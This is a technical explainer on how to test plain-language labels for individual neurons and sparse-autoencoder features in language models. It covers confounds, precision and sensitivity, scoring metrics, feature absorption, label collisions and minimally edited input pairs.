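# Testing what a single neuron responds to: edited inputs, multiple datasets and confound checks

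## What a claim about one neuron says

A neuron explanation is a short, plain-language description of what makes one small component of a neural network active. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how a trained network gets from its input to its output, have attached labels such as "days of the week", "colour-related words" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" to components of language models. They hope to use such labels to check models for bias, edit what a model has learned, or judge whether it is safe. Most labels are based on a list of texts that strongly activated the component and a reader's impression of what those texts share. Texts that share one property usually share others too, so a label needs testing before anyone relies on it.

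### Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a piece of text that may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte of a character. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses test sentences in which OpenAI's model GPT-2 XL splits "Einstein" into two tokens, "E" and "instein", and "magenta" into "mag" and "enta". Some Arabic letters take two tokens each. The model computes its internal numbers token by token, so a component that seems to detect a word may detect only a fragment of it.

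Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the vector for token $j$ after layer $i$ as

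$$r_j^{(i)} = r_j^{(i-1)} + a_j^{(i)} + m_j^{(i)},$$

where $a$ is the attention block's output and $m$ the MLP's. Between its input and its output the MLP computes a longer vector, $h_j^{(i)}$, and each coordinate of $h$ is one neuron. In the simplest design a neuron takes a weighted sum of its input, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero: $\max(0, w \cdot x + b)$. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that token, and the neuron fires when the activation exceeds zero or some threshold that the researcher states. The MLP then multiplies each activation by that neuron's own fixed vector of output weights and adds up the products to get $m$. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons.

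Neurons in a language model are much easier to observe than neurons in a brain. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. Interpreting the recordings is harder, partly because many neurons have no single meaning.

### Why one neuron often fires on unrelated things

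Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it encodes each concept with its own combination of neurons, and these combinations overlap. The overlap does little harm if the concepts rarely appear together, as with Korean and Russian text.

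Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several concepts. Bricken and colleagues give a toy calculation in which mixing concepts lowers the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) even without superposition. Take a model with a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training would therefore favour the neuron that fires on both.

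Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get cleaner units out of the same activations. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train on activations they have recorded from the first. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f_1, \dots, f_F$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

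$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalizes every coordinate above zero, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from only a few of them. Each coordinate is an SAE feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the copies captured at least 65% of the variance in the original activations. One feature is active on mentions and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

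It is less clear than it seemed in 2024 that features are better units than neurons. A feature is a learned approximation to the model and can have faults. One is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" doesn't fire on algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature fires instead. Arora and colleagues found that, on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, it took no more neurons than SAE features to reproduce the model's behaviour. Some features also closely match single neurons. In an SAE trained on the output of one MLP in Google's Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that 4.39% of the features closely matched a single neuron, and that those features accounted for 19.2% of active tokens. The tests of a label are much the same for neurons and features, and "unit" can refer to either.

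### How a unit gets its label

For years the method was to read. A researcher ran a large collection of text through the model, sorted the texts by how strongly they activated the unit, and looked for a common thread in the top-activating examples. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the reading to another language model, GPT-4, and applied it to every neuron in GPT-2 XL. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, it runs as follows:

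1. Run 50,000 texts through the model under study and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 those texts, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the explanation, without the activations, to a simulator (GPT-4 again), which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some evaluation texts.
4. Compare the predictions $s_i$ with the true activations $a_i$ over all $n$ tokens, using the correlation coefficient

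$$\rho = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(a_i - \mu_a)(s_i - \mu_s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each series.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and a score near 0 means the explanation doesn't help predict them. Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random texts may not activate the neuron at all. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mix of top-activating and random texts.

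The results were modest. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the web announcement for the paper, reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 but says that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It also says that the explanations were "simply describing a correlation" and might fail on text unlike the sample. The method is nevertheless now standard for both neurons and SAE features, and it has become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Later systems have tried to improve the descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, splits a polysemantic neuron's behaviour into several components before describing it, and reports higher correlation scores than methods that write one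 summary in a single pass.

### Three claims under one label

If a neuron is labeled "French text", a reader may take this to mean that it fires whenever the text is French, that it fires only on French, or that the model uses it to handle French, for instance to make French words more likely to come next. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

Huang and colleagues make the first two explicit by reading an explanation $E$ as a set of strings, and the label as the claim that, for every test input $q$,

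$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in E .$$

The double arrow combines two claims, that the unit fires on everything in the set and that it is silent on everything outside it. Few labels come with evidence for both. Bricken and colleagues tried to establish both for a handful of features, along with a third claim about the features' effect on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues set out to show only that, for the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others, the concept is present when the feature fires and changing the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They did not claim that the bridge feature fires on every mention of the bridge.

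Watching a unit fire cannot settle a claim about how the model uses it. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that the information one can read from neurons differs from the information the model relies on. A unit's activation may track French only because French text has many effects inside the network, most of which never affect the output. Even when a unit does affect the output, its firing pattern doesn't show what its role is. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might prepare the model to capitalise the next word or might keep a running count of sentences. Telling these apart takes an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation and observes the output.

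Testing one neuron at a time can also hide its role in a group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports six neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that together favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them has almost no effect on the model. The claim that one of the six "handles" the rule is therefore partly true, but a test that removes only that neuron could seem to refute it.

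### Confounds

A neuron whose twenty top-activating examples are all passages of French may be responding to French or to accented letters. A neuron that fires on "é" and "è" in any language could produce the same list if the dataset contains a lot of French and little other text with accents. The accents are a confound, a property that occurs alongside the claimed concept in the data and could explain the firing by itself.

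Reading more French passages from the top of the list doesn't help, because they all have both properties. A useful test needs text with only one of them, such as a French sentence without accents ("le chat dort sur la table") or a Spanish sentence with several. If the neuron detects accents rather than French, it will not fire on the first sentence, but a list of top-activating examples cannot include an input on which the neuron doesn't fire. Accented Spanish could appear on the list, but only if the collection includes enough of it and the neuron fires on it strongly enough to outrank the French. The list therefore depends on the collection as well as on the neuron, and the person reading it sees only the combined result.

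Accents are only one possible confound. French passages in a collection may also come from the same few websites or open with the same boilerplate. Researchers can rule out only the confounds they have thought of, which is one reason the rest of the evidence matters.

### The unit as a detector

It helps to treat the unit as a detector of the claimed concept, much like a smoke alarm, and to count its mistakes. A false positive is an input that lacks the concept but makes the unit fire. A false negative is an input that has the concept but leaves the unit silent. With TP for the number of inputs that have the concept and make the unit fire, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

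$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that occur on inputs containing the concept. Sensitivity is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the neuron fires.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example of why both are necessary. An image model has a neuron that fires on pets. The test set is six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three. Four possible labels score as follows.

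| Label | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Checking only the pictures that activate the neuron amounts to measuring precision, and on that measure "animal" does as well as "pet". The bear, the monkey and the flamingo are what give the wrong label away. (Readers who go to the papers should beware of the names. Oikarinen and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, treat the explanation as the predictor of the neuron, so what they call recall is precision in the sense above, and what they call precision is sensitivity.)

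Real units are messier, as an SAE feature for Arabic script examined by Bricken and colleagues shows. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, so its precision is 0.81, roughly 600 times what random firing would give. Precision depends heavily on how strongly the feature fires. Only 25% of its weakest firings are on Arabic, against 98% of those with an activation above 5, so a list of top-activating examples would have shown only Arabic. The weak firings may matter less to the output, but that isn't safe to assume for every unit. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's effect on the network's output is spread quite evenly over all inputs, well beyond those that activate it most.

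The Arabic feature has false negatives too. In a random sample, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired on those same five. The highest-ranked examples don't reveal such gaps, which can be large. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's activating examples and counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

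A high simulation score offers little protection against a wrong label. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". Its sensitivity is about one half. The simulation score comes from five top-activating texts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about one in 200. The rest of the time, the wrong label can get a perfect score, which helps explain why their audit found high error rates even among the best-scoring explanations from Bills and colleagues.

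## Counting false positives and false negatives

The label "the years 2000 and 2001" can pass simulation scoring because a sample of ten texts almost never contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, a researcher would have to draw about 700 random texts for an even chance of finding one. It takes much less work to write texts that contain "2001" and count how often the neuron fails to fire, which gives the false positives. To count false negatives, the researcher has to start from texts where the neuron fires and check whether the label covers them, because nobody can guess in advance what else a neuron responds to. Huang and colleagues made both counts for the best-scoring GPT-2 XL labels from Bills and colleagues.

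### From a label to test sentences

A language model receives only strings, so Huang and colleagues treat a label as a set of strings. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and any number of other phrases. No test can use them all, so it must use a finite sample, and the choice of sample affects the result. English speakers also differ on whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes the end points, and the researchers decided that it does.

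To estimate sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each one. For the label "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful", "crucial", "ignore" and "forgive". Sensitivity is the share of these sentences in which the neuron fires on the listed phrase. If a phrase spans several tokens, the highest activation counts. For the label "the years 2000 and 2001", about half of the sentences would contain "2001", however rare it is in ordinary text, so the test would catch a neuron that doesn't fire on "2001".

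To estimate precision, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fits the label. One of their sample prompts gives GPT-3.5 twenty strings and the label "color-related words". GPT-3.5 accepted "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue" and rejected the other fifteen, including "phoenix", "grandchildren", "narrow" and "hawaii". The neuron's precision on that list would be 0.25.

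Mistakes by GPT-3.5 would cause errors in the count, so the researchers checked the sentences by hand and removed any that were wrong or ambiguous before scoring. Over 95% were valid. Most of the invalid ones were for labels about spelling, because a language model has no direct access to the letters inside a token. A simple pattern-matching program handles those labels better.

### What the counts showed

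About 1,700 of GPT-2 XL's neurons had a label with a simulation score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these at random. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the sentences that fitted its label, and 50% of the strings on which it fired fitted the label. Sensitivity was thus 0.64 and precision 0.50. The usual way to combine the two is their harmonic mean, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

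F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Its mean over the 300 neurons was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired labels with neurons at random. GPT-4's labels therefore carry information about the neurons, but they are far from picking out all and only the inputs each neuron responds to.

The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, so among these 300 neurons a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label. All of them scored between 0.8 and 1, the range a reader would trust most. A range this narrow tends to weaken any correlation, so the score could still be useful across the whole network.

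This test may be too strict on precision, because it counts any activation above zero as a firing. GPT-4 wrote its labels from the strongest activations, and Bills and colleagues offered a high score as evidence about a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Precision may be higher among strong firings, as it was for the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues. But I would not expect a higher threshold to make the labels accurate. A neuron that is silent at a threshold of zero is silent at every higher threshold, so the 36% miss rate could only rise.

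Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons. For each label, they picked the neurons with the most similar labels and trained a simple classifier to predict from those neurons' activations whether the label applied. F1 was 0.60 with one neuron and 0.73 with sixteen. But sixteen randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so a trained classifier can get most of that score from almost any sixteen neurons.

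The individual errors are more informative than the averages. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was silent on a sentence that opens with "Thursday", and the days it missed were ones that didn't follow "on". It also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", so the preposition seems to matter at least as much as the day. Among 100 labels with false positives that the researchers inspected by hand, at least six involved opposites. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly to major changes. Most false positives were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent group of their own, as one would expect from superposition. Labels about the form of a string had somewhat higher sensitivity than the rest (0.78 against 0.62).

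A low F1 therefore shows that the label doesn't match the neuron, but the neuron may still have a describable pattern. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats both human concepts and units as sets of inputs. On this view, the inputs that fire a unit always form a concept, though people may have no word for it, and a unit looks polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. A better description than the tested label may exist, though it may be long.

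Some of the mismatch also comes from loose wording. More than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta or only mozzarella and tomato sauce, so the false-positive count depends on how GPT-3.5 reads the phrase. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium for explanations, though readers would need training to use it.

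### Choosing a score

Precision depends on the mix of texts in the test set, and sensitivity does not. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of the texts that have a concept and on 1% of those that lack it. With equal numbers of each, its precision is $0.9/(0.9+0.01) \approx 0.99$. In a corpus where one text in a thousand has the concept, it is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.08.$$

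Both figures are correct, but neither means much unless the researcher reports how the texts were sampled. Most concepts are rare, so a score must still be useful when nearly every test input is a negative.

Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether 18 scores penalize both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. For their neuron that fires on pets, a good score should be higher for "pet" than for "animal" (too broad) or "dog" (too narrow). F1 meets this requirement, with 1 for "pet", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.67 for "animal".

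They turned the example into two general tests. Each starts from a list that records, for every input, whether the correct concept is present.

- In the missing-labels test, the researcher deletes each positive entry with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, the researcher adds positive entries at random until there are about twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. If $m$ of $n$ inputs have the concept, each of the others becomes positive with probability $m/(n-m)$.

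A usable score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1, then measured the share of units for which it fell by more than 0.001. They did this for real units in image and language models and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units every time. The table gives some results for real units.

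| Score | Fell when half the labels were missing | Fell when the labels were doubled | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (top-activating inputs only) | 99% | 0% | no |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | no |
| Correlation, top-activating and random inputs | 88% | 60% | no |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
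| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |

AUC is the chance that a random positive input ranks above a random negative one. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity as the threshold moves. Intersection over union (IoU) is $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$. Because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, IoU and F1 always rank labels in the same order.

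Rare concepts explain most of the failures. Suppose a unit fires exactly on a concept present in a share $\gamma$ of inputs. Deleting half of the labels turns half of its firings into false positives, so $TP = FP = \gamma/2$ and $F_1 = \gamma/(\gamma + \gamma/2) = 2/3$. Doubling the labels creates as many false negatives as there are true positives, which also gives an F1 of 2/3. Neither result depends on $\gamma$. Accuracy, the share of all inputs on which label and unit agree, falls only to $1 - \gamma/2$ when half of the labels are deleted and to $1 - \gamma$ when they are doubled. If one input in ten thousand has the concept, a label that misses half the cases still has an accuracy of 0.99995.

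The zero in the first row of the table shows the problem with looking only at top-activating inputs, which never include the extra inputs that a broad label wrongly covers. Adding random inputs helps little when those extra inputs are rare. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. If the label wrongly covers one input in a thousand, the 25 random inputs include none of those errors about 97.5% of the time. A researcher can oversample strong activations and then weight the results to undo the bias. This makes the estimate correct on average, but it will still be very noisy if the sample has very few inputs with the concept.

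*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a real feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high simulation score because every phrase that activates the feature contains the word. But its sensitivity is poor, because the feature doesn't fire on most other uses of "stop". According to the paper, this failure gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

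The detection score, now a common alternative to simulation, has the same problem. A judge model reads the label and a passage and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in the passage. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses plain accuracy as the score, meaning the share of test passages for which the judge's prediction is correct. The result depends on which passages are chosen. If half of them activate the feature and the rest are random text, a judge given the label "stop" will be right nearly every time. The score drops only if the set includes passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature.

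Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose meaning is known, mostly neurons in a classifier's final layer, each of which stands for one output category. They measured how reliably each score ranks correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs did best (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Correlation on top-activating and random inputs got 0.66. The continuous scores probably do better because F1 and IoU reduce each activation to fired or silent, and no single threshold suits every unit. Final-layer neurons may differ from hidden ones, so this ranking is weaker evidence than the two label tests. Cosine similarity also has the weakness that adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes the score.

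Correlation, AUPRC and F1 are reasonable defaults, but they need a concept label for every input in the test, which is expensive. Generating texts to match the concept is cheaper, but it mislabels some inputs, because the generated texts count as positives and all other texts as negatives, even though some of those also contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using generated texts to measure sensitivity and real texts, judged by humans or models, to measure precision, as Huang and colleagues had done earlier.

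### Testing a feature without its label

If a neuron doesn't fire on a text that fits its label, the label is wrong, because the neuron is part of the model. With an SAE feature, either the label or the feature can be at fault, because the feature is a learned approximation. Tian and colleagues remove this ambiguity by not using a label. They search two million tokens for passages on which the feature fires and extract each firing token with the ten tokens on either side. They keep 15 excerpts, the ten strongest and five sampled in proportion to activation strength. GPT-4.1-mini reads these excerpts, with the firing tokens marked, and writes new texts. The researchers then count the feature's firings on the new texts. In their example, the excerpts all mention watermelons, and one of the new texts is about a watermelon-eating competition at a birthday party.

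In early trials the researchers also gave the model an automatic label for the feature. With the label, the new texts activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

The 82 well-labelled features that fired on at most half of their new texts come from a single SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. The SAE has about a million features and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Across all the features tested in that SAE, the correlation between sensitivity and the automated interpretability score was only 0.24.

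Low sensitivity might mean only that GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad texts. To check, Tian and colleagues showed raters 102 texts, each beside several excerpts that had made a feature fire. The set had 62 new texts on which the feature had not fired, 24 real excerpts on which it had, and 16 texts written for a different feature. The raters, who included at least one of the researchers, did not know which was which. They judged 79% of the non-firing texts indistinguishable from the excerpts beside them, compared with 83% of the real excerpts. Only one non-firing text was rated unrelated, while all 16 texts written for a different feature were rated unrelated or weakly related. This is good evidence that features do fail to fire on texts that fit them, at least for features with high interpretability scores, the only ones checked.

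The one visible flaw is that about 30% of the new texts have five or fewer tokens before the word that should fire the feature, and features fail more often in those texts. Eight features had an interpretability score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. Three of them probably scored zero because the new texts began with the target word.

The filtering is a bigger limitation. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if they found 15 passages in the two million tokens where it fired, and if it still fired on at least 90% of the shortened excerpts. The second condition is sensible, since a feature that needs a page of context would otherwise look insensitive. But the filters excluded 51% of the Gemma Scope features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. The remaining sample is biased towards common features that need little context, and the results don't cover most features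 in the widest SAEs.

### Do larger SAEs have less reliable features?

Among the features that passed the filters, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they tested. Among SAEs with the same number of features, those that allow more features to be active at once had higher sensitivity.

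Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reach a different conclusion about the cause. They study TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each token and set the rest to zero. Instead of new texts on the same theme, they use paraphrases of a text on which the feature fired. If $A_i(x) = 1$ means that feature $i$ fires on text $x$, its sensitivity is

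$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; \mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\left[A_i(x') = 1\right],$$

the average chance that it also fires on a paraphrase $x'$.

One study trained SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$. For rare features, defined as those that fire between 0.5% and 5% of the time, sensitivity fell from 0.645 at $k=32$ to 0.497 at $k=128$. Average sensitivity barely changed with width (0.575, 0.589 and 0.570). SAEs with larger $k$ reconstructed the model's activations more accurately, so the usual measure of SAE quality improved while these features became less reliable.

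A feature in a TopK SAE can turn off because another feature's score has passed its own, even if its own score has hardly changed. At larger $k$, the scores on either side of the cut-off are closer together, so a change of wording can reorder them. Features nearest the cut-off dropped out on 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

The two studies disagree about the effects of SAE width and of allowing more active features, perhaps because they tested very different sets of features. The TopK experiments used at most 12,288 features, whereas the Gemma Scope SAEs that Tian and colleagues compared had between 65,000 and a million. A feature that fires 0.5% of the time is also several hundred times as common as the rarest ones Tian and colleagues included. Paraphrasing is a harsher test for some features, because a feature for a particular word should stop firing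 when the paraphrase drops that word, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. For now, it is safer to measure sensitivity for the features one intends to use than to infer it from the size of the SAE.

### Absorption

Some false negatives are known to occur because another feature fires instead of the one being tested. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always clear. In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but feature 1085 fires on that word in its various spellings.

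The model still has the information that "short" starts with S, but on this word a more specific feature, 1085, has absorbed the role of the general feature, 6510. The output direction of feature 1085 has a small component along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as that of feature 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so its contribution is similar. Setting feature 1085 to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature. This effect disappeared once the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085.

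The penalty in SAE training favors this arrangement. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, and let the activation vector on "short" be $p + s$. An SAE with one feature for each direction fires both, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "short" feature instead has the output direction $p + s$, it can reconstruct the vector while the "starts with S" feature stays silent, at a penalty of $\lambda\lVert p+s \rVert = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$. Both versions reconstruct the vector exactly, so the one with the gap has the lower loss. The lower penalty is possible because "short" never occurs without an initial S. In a toy model with four concepts, Chanin and colleagues found that the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for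 the more general concept developed this kind of gap.

To measure absorption in real SAEs, they first find the features that together act as the detector for a letter. Next they collect the tokens that all of these features miss but that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, gets right. For each such token they test which feature matters most to the model's spelling answer. They count the token as absorbed if one feature clearly dominates and its output direction overlaps with the probe's. The absorption rate is

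$$\frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

Every SAE tested showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features, which fits the pattern Tian and colleagues found. The measure probably understates absorption because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed part or the general feature fires only weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the information about the first letter has moved to another token.

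Sparsity also shifts the balance between false positives and false negatives. SAEs with few active features tended to learn first-letter features with high precision and low sensitivity, while those with many tended towards the reverse. A feature's published precision therefore depends partly on how sparse the SAE was trained to be.

Absorption is hard to catch when testing a label because the gaps it leaves are narrow and hard to predict. A tester who samples 20 words beginning with S will probably not pick "short", so the feature will seem to fire on all such words. The Arabic feature that missed the prefix "al-" while another Arabic feature fired on it may be a similar case. If a feature doesn't fire, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has not represented the concept. This matters most when someone wants to use a feature as an alarm for something like deception or bias.

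### One label for many units

These counts test one label against one unit, so a label can do well on all of them and still not distinguish its unit from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, a small model. They had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers.

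McCann expresses the loss in bits. Singling out one feature among 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, so the reader is still 2.85 bits short and must choose among about $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ features.

Detection scores cannot register this. They depend only on the label and on when the one unit fires, so two features that fire on the same test passages and share a label must get the same score. "Plural nouns" could be an accurate description of all 101 features. The annotators' own notes suggest that the features nevertheless differ. Some respond to plural nouns in algebra or scientific writing, some in several languages, and one note says "mainly in PPs, object position. not sure if spurious". (A PP is a prepositional phrase.)

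To penalise such labels, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For a feature $f$, the tester finds the $k$ features whose firings overlap most with those of $f$. For each such neighbour $g$, the tester draws pairs of texts: $t_f$, which fires $f$ but not $g$, and $t_g$, which fires $g$ but not $f$. A judge model reads the label of $f$ and estimates the probability $J(t)$ that a text $t$ fires the feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge puts the right text higher, averaged over the neighbours:

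$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\left[J(t_f) > J(t_g)\right].$$

A label that fits $f$ and $g$ equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score.

If a researcher only wants to know what sort of text fires a feature, "plural nouns" may be good enough, and some labels may repeat because the model represents the same concept at several layers. The repetition matters more when someone claims that the model uses "the plural-noun feature" to choose a verb, since there are 101 candidates. The 722 labels were short, about three words on average, and came from a single project, so the 82.1% may not hold for other collections. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often but did not measure them, and has not yet run the discrimination score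 with a judge model.

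## Minimally edited inputs

Precision and sensitivity measure how well a label fits a unit, but not which property of a text makes the unit fire. The label "French text" can score well on both even if the unit responds only to accented letters. To separate the two properties, a researcher can take a French sentence, remove the accents, and compare the unit's activation on the two versions. The versions form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one chosen property and as little else as possible.

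Removing accents can also change a text's meaning. "Le café est fermé" means "the café is closed", but without accents the last word becomes "ferme", which means "farm" or "firm". The tokens probably change too. A pair of texts is minimal when few properties differ, however many letters do. Inserting "not" adds one short word but reverses the meaning of a sentence. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal pair as two texts that differ in exactly one concept, within a mathematical model in which hidden concepts generate each text. In that model, several combinations of concepts can generate the same text, and some concepts leave no visible trace in it. An editor can change only the words, so there may be no edit that changes one concept alone.

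### From a claim to a set of pairs

Suppose someone claims that a neuron detects apologies. A test with minimal pairs goes as follows.

1. Write down the claim and its rivals. The claim is that the neuron fires when the speaker apologises. It might instead fire on the word "sorry", on polite phrasing, or on sentences that begin with "I".
2. Write pairs that change one of these properties and keep the others fixed, using many different topics and words.
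3. Check every pair. Both versions should have the same number of tokens, the tokens should line up, and both should read naturally.
4. Decide which token's activation to record, before running the model on any of the pairs.
5. Subtract the two activations within each pair, and examine all the differences as well as their average.

Token counts matter because length often correlates with the concept being tested. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a model's internal activations on mathematics problems and factual questions, and found that prompt length alone very strongly predicted which kind of prompt it was. Matching each mathematics problem with a factual question of nearly identical length left only 20 usable examples, so the researchers matched more loosely, within bands of length. This reduced the problem but left differences in vocabulary and subject. Someone who writes the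 pairs can control length from the start.

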